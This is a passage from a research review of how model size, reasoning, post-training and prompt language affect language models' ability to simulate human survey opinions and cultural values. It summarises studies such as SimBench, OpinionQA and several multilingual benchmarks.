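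The benefit of size may also depend on how much information the prompt contains about the respondents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions to a Chinese corporate scandal. When the prompt contained no information about the respondent, size had no consistent effect. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, the distance from the real distribution of answers fell from 0.54 to 0.47 on religion but rose from 0.30 to 0.41 on immigration. When the prompt included details about each respondent, larger models used them better and predicted individual answers more accurately. This supports the idea that size improves steerability more than default answers.

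Larger models may predict group answers better because they know more. Hu and colleagues compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on other tests. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects, 0.79 with a test of instruction-following and 0.48 with competition mathematics. But eight models are too few to rank these abilities with much confidence. By the usual formula, the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, so the correlation doesn't show that knowledge improves the predictions.

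### Extra reasoning time doesn't help

Hu and colleagues tested reasoning by giving two reasoning models more room to think and by telling two other models to work through the question step by step before stating percentages.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

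The largest change was 1.4 points, and half of the changes were losses. Studies of other models have found much the same. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that reasoning did not consistently bring the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models closer to the answers of real subgroups, and sometimes moved them further away. Wang and colleagues compared the "thinking" and ordinary versions of two larger Qwen3 models on four topics. When the models were given no information about the respondent, the thinking version was further from the real distribution in six of the eight comparisons. This comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning because the two versions also differ in post-training.

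Reasoning fails here even though it helps so much with mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that it makes the simulated people too rational, whereas real respondents often answer on instinct. *Beyond Averages* (2026) suggests instead that writing out reasons commits a model to a single justification, which narrows the range of its answers. That makes sense when a model gives one person's answer at a time, but it is less convincing for SimBench, where a model estimates percentages and can reason its way to a 50/50 split. A simpler possibility is that the task depends mostly on knowing what people think, and more reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

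### Post-training helps where people agree and hurts where they don't

Scores differ between questions on which people mostly agree and questions that divide them, which the averages don't show. Hu and colleagues took 13 pairs of base models and their tuned versions and sorted the questions by normalized entropy. This is the entropy of the human answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options, and it runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split.

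Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on the questions where respondents agreed most. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score once entropy passed about 0.8. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94.

On a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24. With five options, a split of 50/25/15/5/5 gives an entropy close to 0.8. This is not an extreme level of disagreement, so tuning tends to hurt on many of the questions that people would call controversial.

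The correlation of −0.94 is calculated from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, so it makes the pattern look more regular than it is for individual questions. In a separate analysis of individual predictions, entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in error. The direction was still the same, with base models more accurate on divided questions and tuned models more accurate on questions with more agreement.

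Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that base models preserve the variety of opinion in their training text, while post-training pushes a model toward a single well-rated answer. The claim about post-training is better supported than the claim about base models. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so a good part of the base models' advantage may come from spreading their guesses evenly across the possible answers, which happens to suit evenly divided populations.

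To estimate the two effects of tuning separately, the researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into a part that works through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's predictions. Tuning lowered it by 0.11, and each unit of entropy was worth 15.6 points, so the loss of entropy cost about 1.7 points. Everything else that tuning changed added 6.5 points:

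total effect = +6.46 − 1.74 = +4.72

These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that nothing outside the control variables affects both the entropy of the predictions and their accuracy. The tuned models also stated percentages while the base models didn't, so the 6.46 points include any advantage of that format. The estimates are reasonable evidence that tuning both helps and hurts, but I wouldn't rely much on their exact sizes.

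### Centaur: training on human choices instead

Another way to improve a base model is to train it on what people actually do. Centaur is a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues trained on a large collection of choices from psychology experiments. Minitaur is the 8-billion-parameter equivalent. Their SimBench scores can be compared with those of the base models and the ordinary assistants:

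| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary assistant | −0.2 | 16.6 |
| Trained on psychology experiments | 14.5 | 8.5 |

Both kinds of training improved the large model, but on different questions. At both sizes, the ordinary assistants did best where people agreed and got worse as disagreement grew. Centaur and Minitaur showed the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better simulator would combine the two kinds of training.

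Oddly, the smaller of the two specialist models did better overall. This shows that the scaling curve for ordinary assistants need not apply to models with different post-training, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish that this kind of training works better at small sizes.

### What happens when the prompt names a group

On the second part of the benchmark, Hu and colleagues compared how well five leading models predicted specific groups' answers and the general population's answers to the same questions. All five did worse on the specific groups, by 1.3 points (DeepSeek-V3) to 4.6 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra reasoning).

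| Characteristic named | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The drop is larger for how religious people are than for which religion they belong to. This is a problem for cultural simulation because religiosity matters a great deal to views on subjects such as family and sexuality, and it varies widely within most countries.

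However, the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so they regard these figures as an upper limit on the difficulty. The drop also doesn't measure steerability. If 50% of the population and 90% of very religious people agree with a statement, a model might predict 52% for the population and 80% for the religious group. Its error grows from 2 points to 10, although its prediction has moved most of the way toward the group's real answer.

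### How much of this applies to culture?

SimBench is good evidence that larger assistants are better at predicting how people answer survey questions. Models did better on opinion surveys than on gambles or moral dilemmas, and the best ones scored about 60 on questions from American opinion polls. But a model can score well without distinguishing between cultures. Its predictions are scored against an even spread over the options, which it could beat by predicting the same typical human answer for every country. Sukiennik and colleagues used a much stricter standard, the global average, and found that models fell short of it for most countries.

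The international coverage is also uneven. The benchmark has 382 test cases linked to Germany and 153 to Bolivia, but only 47 to China and 16 to Indonesia. The overall score could therefore rise even if predictions barely improve for some of the world's largest populations.

All the questions are in English, including those that surveyors originally asked in other languages. Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid mixing up knowledge of people's opinions with skill in their languages. Because they used only English, the scaling curves can't show what happens when an Indonesian asks a question in Indonesian.

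Because SimBench asks for percentages, it tests what a model can report about a group rather than how varied the model's own answers are. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's stated percentages were closer to real American opinion than repeated role-play in 77% of cases. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a similar advantage for stated percentages on the World Values Survey. A model can therefore score higher on SimBench and still give nearly the same answer every time someone asks for its opinion.

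### Newer models

The models in SimBench date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score still seems to be the highest. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (November 2026) still gave 40.8 as the best result. Newer models would probably score higher because they know more, but this is a guess based on the earlier trend.

The closest substitute is a test by Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, which covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its main tasks use economic games and a personality questionnaire, so it isn't a test of cultural opinion either. For the strongest models, it compares the spread of predicted answers with the spread among real people, where 1 would be a perfect match:

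| Model | Spread relative to humans |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 |
| Centaur | 0.93 |

The spread barely changed between the older and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some narrowness is expected, because most of the tasks ask about individuals, and the best guess about an individual is usually less extreme than the person's actual answer. Centaur avoids the narrowness but is poor at predicting individuals, ranking 2nd of 20 on distributions and 18th on individual answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were in the top three on both.

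Newer releases were not consistently better at matching distributions. Claude Opus 5 ranked 3rd, up from 9th for Opus 4.6. But GPT-4.1 was in the top five, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 11th despite being among the best at predicting individuals.

Additional training on human behavior seems to help more reliably. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model on such data, which improved the models' predicted distributions by 46 to 63% and their predictions about individuals by 4 to 12%. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with Chiron, a model trained partly on simulated respondents whose answers match the averages and spread in published experiments. On 15 experiments left out of its training, Chiron's predicted effect sizes were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with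 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general models. Predicting too little spread makes such errors larger, because effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them.

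## Playing a member of a group versus describing the group

SimBench tests estimation, but many uses of simulated people need emulation, in which the model answers as individuals. For example, a company testing an advertisement on simulated customers needs each one to react individually, and needs their reactions to vary as much as those of real customers. A model may be good at only one of these tasks, and scaling may not improve both equally.

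### Early evidence that tuning narrows the answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American public opinion. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they took the probability that a model gave each option and scored its similarity to a group's real answers:

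A = 1 − W / (N − 1)

*N* is the number of options. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it accounts for the order of the options. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

OpenAI's base models matched the public better than its tuned models did. The table shows three of them, with no group named in the prompt:

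| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (small base model) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| davinci (large base model) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even on topics that divide Americans. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

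Santurkar and colleagues then prompted the models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most models improved modestly, but by similar amounts for every group, so the gaps between well and poorly represented groups remained. The exception was ada, which had the best default scores in the table but did not improve when the prompt named a group. Its default scores may be high mostly because it spreads its answers fairly evenly.

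*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) used written statements instead of multiple choice. Each persona combined a demographic with a stance. An "incongruous" persona holds a view that is less common in its demographic, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Among Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

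The models wrote statements in each persona's voice, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance. The share of supporting statements was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. GPT-3.5-turbo was the most steerable of the seven models, but its statements for a given persona varied the least in meaning, less than half as much as those of Llama 2 Chat 70B.

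Comparisons within model families suggest that better models give broader portraits, although the evidence above might suggest the opposite. The first two columns below give success on incongruous political personas, and the last two give the average distance in meaning between statements for the same persona.

| Model | Success, 7B | Success, 70B | Variety, 7B | Variety, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
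| Tulu 2, supervised fine-tuning | 63.8% | 75.6% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| Tulu 2, plus preference optimization | 69.5% | 81.5% | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 78.7% | 78.5% | 0.353 | 0.415 |

The larger model gave more varied statements in all three families, and the larger Tulu models were much better at playing unusual people. Variety differed more between kinds of post-training than between sizes, although Llama 2 Chat also had different training data. Liu, Diab and Fried had no human statements to compare with the models' statements, so the test can't show whether the extra variety made the personas more realistic.

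### Separating emulation from estimation

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (August 2026) proposed in *Emulate or Estimate?* that studies of simulated opinion disagree partly because they test two different tasks. They gave both tasks to three pairs of base and tuned models, using 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered for Americans in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and upper-income people.

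For emulation, each model wrote 100 answers per question without seeing the options. Base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just said, for instance, "I am a Democrat." Tuned models were prompted to answer as a person with that attribute. A separate language model then matched each answer to one of the survey's options. Its matches agreed with a human annotator's 74% of the time, so the measured errors include some noise from the matching.

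For estimation, the models saw the options and stated percentages. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers:

| Model pair | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Tuned models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs, and base models were better at emulation in all three. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the estimation test, had the lowest error of all, at 0.142.

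The base models won at emulation mainly because the tuned models did badly. An even spread over the options would have had an error of 0.271, about the same as the base models' error. The base models look better on Wasserstein distance, where they beat the even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons. Even when they got the exact shares wrong, they usually put the answers near the right part of the scale.

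The tuned models mostly failed by repeating themselves. Their answers to the same question were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' answers were, measured by shared pairs of neighboring words. Grief-Albert and colleagues had already raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 1.5 to encourage variety.

For each of the 15 pairs among the six groups, they also compared the distance between the two groups' simulated answers with the distance between their real answers. The simulated differences were about 0.7 times the real ones for base models and about twice the real ones for tuned models. Base models were also better at ranking which pairs differed most, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for tuned models.

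A lack of variety within groups can by itself exaggerate or erase the differences between them. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a gap of 20 percentage points. A model that gives every member of a party that party's most common answer would widen the gap to 100 points. If 60% of one party and 80% of the other supported the policy, the same model would make the parties identical.

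The 0.7 figure for base models may be a little too high. With about 80 usable answers per group, two samples from the same four-option distribution would differ by roughly 0.1 by chance. Some of the apparent difference between the base models' groups is probably noise, although noise wouldn't explain why the models ranked the real differences fairly well.

### The assistant playing a part

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer one explanation for why tuning has opposite effects on the two tasks. A base model can continue text by many kinds of writer. Post-training teaches it to write consistently as one character, the helpful assistant. When a user then asks for a Republican's opinion, the model gives the assistant's impression of a Republican, and repeated requests produce much the same impression. Estimation suits the assistant better because it involves answering a factual question, which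 a helpful assistant would try to do accurately.

A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs, with no character involved. This alone would make answers repetitive and, by the arithmetic above, could exaggerate group differences. It would harm estimation less, because a model that always gives the same reply can still reply "60/40".

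The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. One useful test would check whether a tuned model uses the same internal representations for different personas. Another would be to find the stage of post-training at which the variety disappears.

### Two sizes of Olmo

The Olmo pairs allow a small test of scale. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned model's estimation error fell from 0.285 to 0.185, but its emulation error rose from 0.372 to 0.427, with increases in all seven conditions. The largest increase was for Americans in general, but the average for the six named groups also rose, from 0.386 to 0.427.

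The larger tuned model was better at ranking which groups differed most (the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.59), but it still exaggerated their differences about twofold. Plausibly, the larger model has learned more about public opinion and can state it directly, but its answers are too repetitive to reflect that knowledge when it plays individuals.

This is only suggestive evidence about scale. Two models can't establish a trend, because any difference between them might be peculiar to that pair. The tuned models also came from different minor versions, Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters and Olmo 3.1 at 32 billion, so their post-training may have differed. That matters because the emulation gap between base and tuned models was more than twice the gap between the two tuned sizes.

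Another limitation is that the questions cover only American economic opinion, which tends to follow party lines, and no model played someone from another country. The answers date from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the measured error may reflect real changes in opinion.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested more sizes in a side experiment, using the probabilities that Qwen3 models assigned to answer letters. Base models beat tuned ones at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the 8-billion base model did best, and the 14-billion one did little better than spreading probability evenly across the answers, possibly because of a bias toward letters in certain positions. Outside researchers can't extend the comparison to the leading companies' largest models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

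### Stated percentages and actual answers

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (October 2026) found a similar gap in *Speak vs. Know* without asking models to write as individuals. They compared the percentages a model states for a country with the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters when told to answer as a typical person from there. On World Values Survey questions, the two methods favored different answers 37% of the time, averaged over three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. For example, a model might state that most people in a country would choose "agree", but choose "disagree" when playing one of them.

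Stated percentages were closer to real opinion than letter probabilities were, with average similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80. The top answers from the two methods were about equally close to the most common human answer, so the advantage of stated percentages came from how they were spread across the answer options. The normalized entropy of the human answers averaged 0.77. The stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the letter probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

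Distance measures strongly favor spread-out answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which also found that stated percentages worked best, reports that a baseline of always choosing a group's most common answer produced an average error of 0.707, while an even spread produced 0.363. A model could therefore pick the majority answer on every question and still score much worse than one that spread its answers evenly without any information about the group.

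The same effect can make a country look well represented by accident. When no country was named, Mongolia was the second-closest match to Olmo 3.1 32B's stated percentages among 66 countries and territories. Opinion in Mongolia happens to be divided almost evenly, so the model's moderate percentages fit it well, even though the training data contained virtually no Mongolian text.

*Speak vs. Know* proposes averaging the two distributions:

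D = w × D_letters + (1 − w) × D_stated

Liu, Kaneko and Chu chose the weight *w* to keep the top answer the model would really give, while staying as close as possible to the stated percentages. In tests on six models and three opinion datasets, the top answer matched the model's own choice 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone. The average distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. On the World Values Survey, the new method moved Mongolia down an average of 11 places.

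This gives researchers a better summary of a model, but the model still gives its users the same answers. The study also didn't compare different sizes within a model family, so it can't show whether the gap between stated percentages and answers shrinks as models grow.

### Flattening and caricature

Some studies of personas find that models flatten groups, while others, in apparent contradiction, find that models exaggerate what makes each group distinctive. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. It found that the models misrepresented groups and made their members too alike. It also warns that naming an identity in a prompt can treat that identity as if it determined a person's views.

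*When Synthetic Users Fail* measures how strongly identity determines the answers. For each question, it calculates η², the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them, and subtracts the value for real people from the value for the model. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks in American survey data, but up to 67% in the simulated answers.

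This failure can occur together with flattening, although the paper presents the two as opposites. η² rises if groups move apart or if they stay in place while their members become more alike.

The paper makes one rough comparison of model sizes, between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. When each model gave single answers to World Values Survey questions as people from 63 countries, accuracy was 17.9% for the smaller model and 24.9% for the larger. The typical excess in η² also rose, from 0.030 to 0.136. The larger model was therefore better at guessing individuals' answers, but it exaggerated how much those answers depend on country more than the smaller model did. It was still much less accurate than a simple table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics, which got 38.8% right.

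Asking for percentages reduced the 70B model's excess to 0.054, so some of the caricature came from making it choose one answer. The 8B model mostly failed to produce valid percentages, so model sizes can't be compared on that task.

Models have the reverse problem on other questions. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to answer as 100 real respondents to the World Values Survey. On half the questions, the models produced arguments for only one side, whatever the person's sex, religion or education. For example, they always supported video surveillance in public places.

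Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested whether this loss of variety is worse for some countries. Models played survey respondents from 12 countries, using descriptions of about 60 words that covered age, religion, trust in others and position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so that 1 means the right amount of spread:

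| Model | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, tuned from that base | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Tulu 3 70B, with extra training on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model showed no gap between the two sets of countries, but its answers were too spread out everywhere. It predicted 50.3% of individual answers correctly, slightly less than the 52.6% it would have gotten by always giving the most common answer to each question, so part of its variety was probably random error. The extra survey training raised Tulu's accuracy to 57.9% but left its answers for Nigerians with only 11% of the real spread.

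Some loss of spread is unavoidable in this test, because people with the same short description often disagree and the model gives only its best guess for each. Ziaei calculates that a perfect guesser would keep about 31% of the real spread on average. The model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it missed differences there that the descriptions could have helped it predict. Adding randomness by raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the overall ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51.

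The clearest failure was on a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, with answers from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 people, although the real average in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o also gave everyone the same answer. This looks like a result of training models to reject domestic violence. That training is desirable for an assistant, but it makes a model worse at simulating people who hold other views.

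### What "persona fidelity" has to specify

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, show how much the effect of model size depends on the definition of success. They use the term "persona collapse" for when a model is given different personas but plays people who are too similar. Eight models played 1,144 invented people, each described by up to 26 attributes, and answered a 44-item personality questionnaire. The researchers compared these answers with those of 2,058 real Americans. In a separate test, the models made moral judgments on a five-point scale.

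| Measure | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between assigned and displayed traits | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Share of the human range covered | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Gap between "high" and "low" personas | 4.2 | 13.7 |
| Moral answer options in effective use, out of 5 | 1.20 | 1.83 |

The larger model followed its instructions better and gave more varied moral judgments, but it covered less of the range of real personalities. It also produced a much larger gap between simulated people with high and low levels of a trait. The table reports this gap as Cohen's *d*, an effect size measured in within-group standard deviations. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the larger model had a similar gap (12.2) and the same coverage.

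Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with ordinary differences between human groups, which are usually 0.5 or less. That standard is too strict, because the prompts assigned high or low levels of the same traits that the questionnaire measured. Among real people, the top and bottom thirds on a normally distributed trait would differ by about 4. Compared with that figure, the small model's gap was about right, and the large model's was more than three times too big.

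Even the effect of adding detail to a persona is disputed. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles bring the distribution of personality scores closer to that of real people, and argues that this matters more than model size. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes often made the simulated people less diverse. Both results could be right, since a simulated population can have realistic average scores while its members respond too similarly in other ways.

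The word "fidelity" also covers different abilities. In *Is He Extroverted?* (2026), it means how well a model identifies relevant traits missing from a description of a user, judged against human annotations. Scores rose from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 32B and then fell for Llama 3.1 70B, but the comparison mixes two model families and has little to do with matching a population's opinions. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tests five kinds of fidelity: whether a simulated population has realistic scores, displays its assigned traits, preserves the correlations between traits, makes decisions that depend on those traits as human decisions do, and makes human-like mistakes.

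Anyone claiming that persona fidelity grows with model size therefore needs to specify whether the model played individuals or stated percentages, and which feature of human answers it was supposed to match. For culture, the most important features are the typical answer in each country, the disagreement within each country and the distance between countries. More variety is not automatically better, so the test should also compare the model's answers with real human answers and with simple baselines, such as an even spread across the options or the most common answer in each country.

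The closest existing test of how scale affects emulation across countries compares Llama 8B with Llama 70B, which are only two sizes and come from different releases. The larger model made better guesses about individuals but also showed stronger stereotypes. Whether emulation appears to improve or worsen with scale therefore depends on whether fidelity is defined as accuracy about individuals or as avoiding stereotypes.

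## Prompting in another language

Users often don't say where they live, so the language of a prompt is a more realistic clue to culture than a named country. It's also a weaker clue, because a question in Danish, unlike a request to answer as a Dane, leaves it unclear whether the user wants a specifically Danish answer. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) treated each language as a stand-in for its dominant culture, but acknowledged that people tend to associate French with France rather than Senegal.

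The language of the prompt affects the answers. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model could express different values in Chinese and English, and that model size also made a large difference. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) found that language changed the cultural context of answers to open-ended questions modeled on real conversations. The answers were also consistently worse in languages with little training text, so speakers of those languages may get answers that are more local but less useful.

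### Imagined surveys in four languages

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also represent its speakers' values better. It compared nine models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The models came from three families: Google's Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (7 to 32 billion) and successive OpenAI "turbo" models.

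The prompts asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write their replies, without naming a country. Another model then labeled each reply as for, against or neither. The value polarity score is the share in favor among the replies that take a side:

score = pro / (pro + con)

If seven imagined people are in favor, one is against and two are neither, the score is 7/8, or 0.875. The corresponding human score is the share of survey respondents in favor. Alignment is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, so a model gets 1 if it ranks the topics in the same order of popularity as the real population does.

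This is a forgiving measure, because a model could overstate support for every topic and still get the order right. Even so, the highest alignment was only about 0.7. Most pairs of countries in the survey data have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95 with each other, so the best model matched its target population about as well as a fairly dissimilar country would have. (The comparison is rough, because the figures for countries use an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.)

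Some of the models' poor performance comes from noise. A model whose answers vary randomly from one attempt to the next will correlate weakly with any population, and a larger model could look better aligned just because its answers are steadier. To correct for this, Rystrøm and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

alignment = model's baseline + *a* × self-consistency + *b* × language capability

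Self-consistency is the correlation between a model's scores on repeated runs of the same topics. Capability is performance on language benchmarks, which usually rises with model size but is distinct from it. The regression estimates *a* separately for each language and *b* for each model family in each language. Each model has its own baseline, so that repeated tests of one model don't count as independent evidence.

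The estimates of *b* were:

| Family | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo 2 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | −0.24 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.30 |

More capable Gemma models were better aligned in all four languages, while more capable OpenAI models were worse aligned in English and Portuguese. The OpenAI results are weak evidence about the effect of size, since those models also differ in post-training. But Gemma and OLMo each come in several sizes, and their results also conflict in English and Portuguese. Each estimate is based on only a few models, so this conflict might not appear in a larger test. Self-consistency had a strong effect in every language (0.41 to 0.72), and the models were generally less consistent than repeated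 samples of real respondents.

### Less American in Danish?

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the answers were closer to American values than to those of the countries where the language is native. For English, they compared against other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and Britain. All nine models had this American bias in English and Portuguese, but only one had it in Danish and none in Dutch. The bias showed no clear trend with size within any model family, although the smallest Gemma model was more biased than the larger ones in every language except Dutch.

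Their explanation is that Danish and Dutch are each spoken mostly in one country, so the training text in those languages is culturally more uniform. However, the models' defaults may already be close to Danish and Dutch values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) tested ten models in 11 languages and found a persistent lean toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. A model with that default could match Dutch opinion better than American opinion without adapting to the Dutch language. Comparing the models' English answers with Danish and Dutch opinion would help separate the two explanations.

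### Larger models answer more alike across languages

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model chooses the same answer when a question is asked in different languages. It used multiple-choice questions on 47 academic subjects, translated into 20 languages. The models included Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion.

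Simple agreement would be misleading here. As *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, so agreement rises with accuracy even if nothing else changes. Mishra and colleagues therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

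Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right in English and 80% right in Spanish. If its mistakes in the two languages were unrelated, it would be right in both 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If the answers actually agree 85% of the time, κ is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A high κ means that the model tends to get the same questions right in both languages and to give the same wrong answers to the others.

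Average κ rose with both model size and accuracy, so larger models' answers became more consistent across languages, by more than their accuracy would explain. Agreement was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to cultural influence on subjects such as ethics and sociology. That may be right, but every question has the same official answer in all 20 languages, so some of the disagreement must be error.

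Larger models were also more consistent across languages on other tests of factual knowledge. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), consistency rose from 0.35 for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.64 for a 12-billion-parameter one. But *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that several models with more than 20 billion parameters still performed unevenly across languages on everyday trivia.

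### Local questions in the local language

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that the language of the prompt tends to matter more in larger models when questions are about particular places, even if larger models answer more alike in every language. The study tested about 80 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions for each of 13 languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu. One set required no local knowledge. The other came mostly from regional exams, and native speakers kept only questions specific to the local culture. The models answered both sets in English and in the local language.

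A model may do worse in Greek because it is bad at Greek, even if it recalls facts about Greece more easily in Greek. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability on one set of questions in one language, and *b* is the question's difficulty, which they assume is the same in both languages. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty. They then calculate three gaps:

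GlobalGap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English)

LocalGap = θ(local, local language) − θ(local, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much worse the model does when it works in the local language. LocalGap is the total difference on local questions. The difference between the two is the extra benefit of asking about a place in its own language.

In the main comparison, GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive, so the models were better at English than at any other language. LocalGap was mixed, with the clearest advantages in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42). But KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. The models could usually access local knowledge better through the local language, even when their weaker command of that language hid this in their test scores.

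LocalGap rose with size in Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and was roughly flat in Qwen 3. KnowledgeGap also tended to rise, but less steadily, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaked near 9 billion parameters. Larger models thus seem to show more of the advantage partly because they handle the local language better. LocalGap also varied with where a model was made. On local questions in Chinese, it averaged 1.07 for Chinese-made models and 0.28 for the others.

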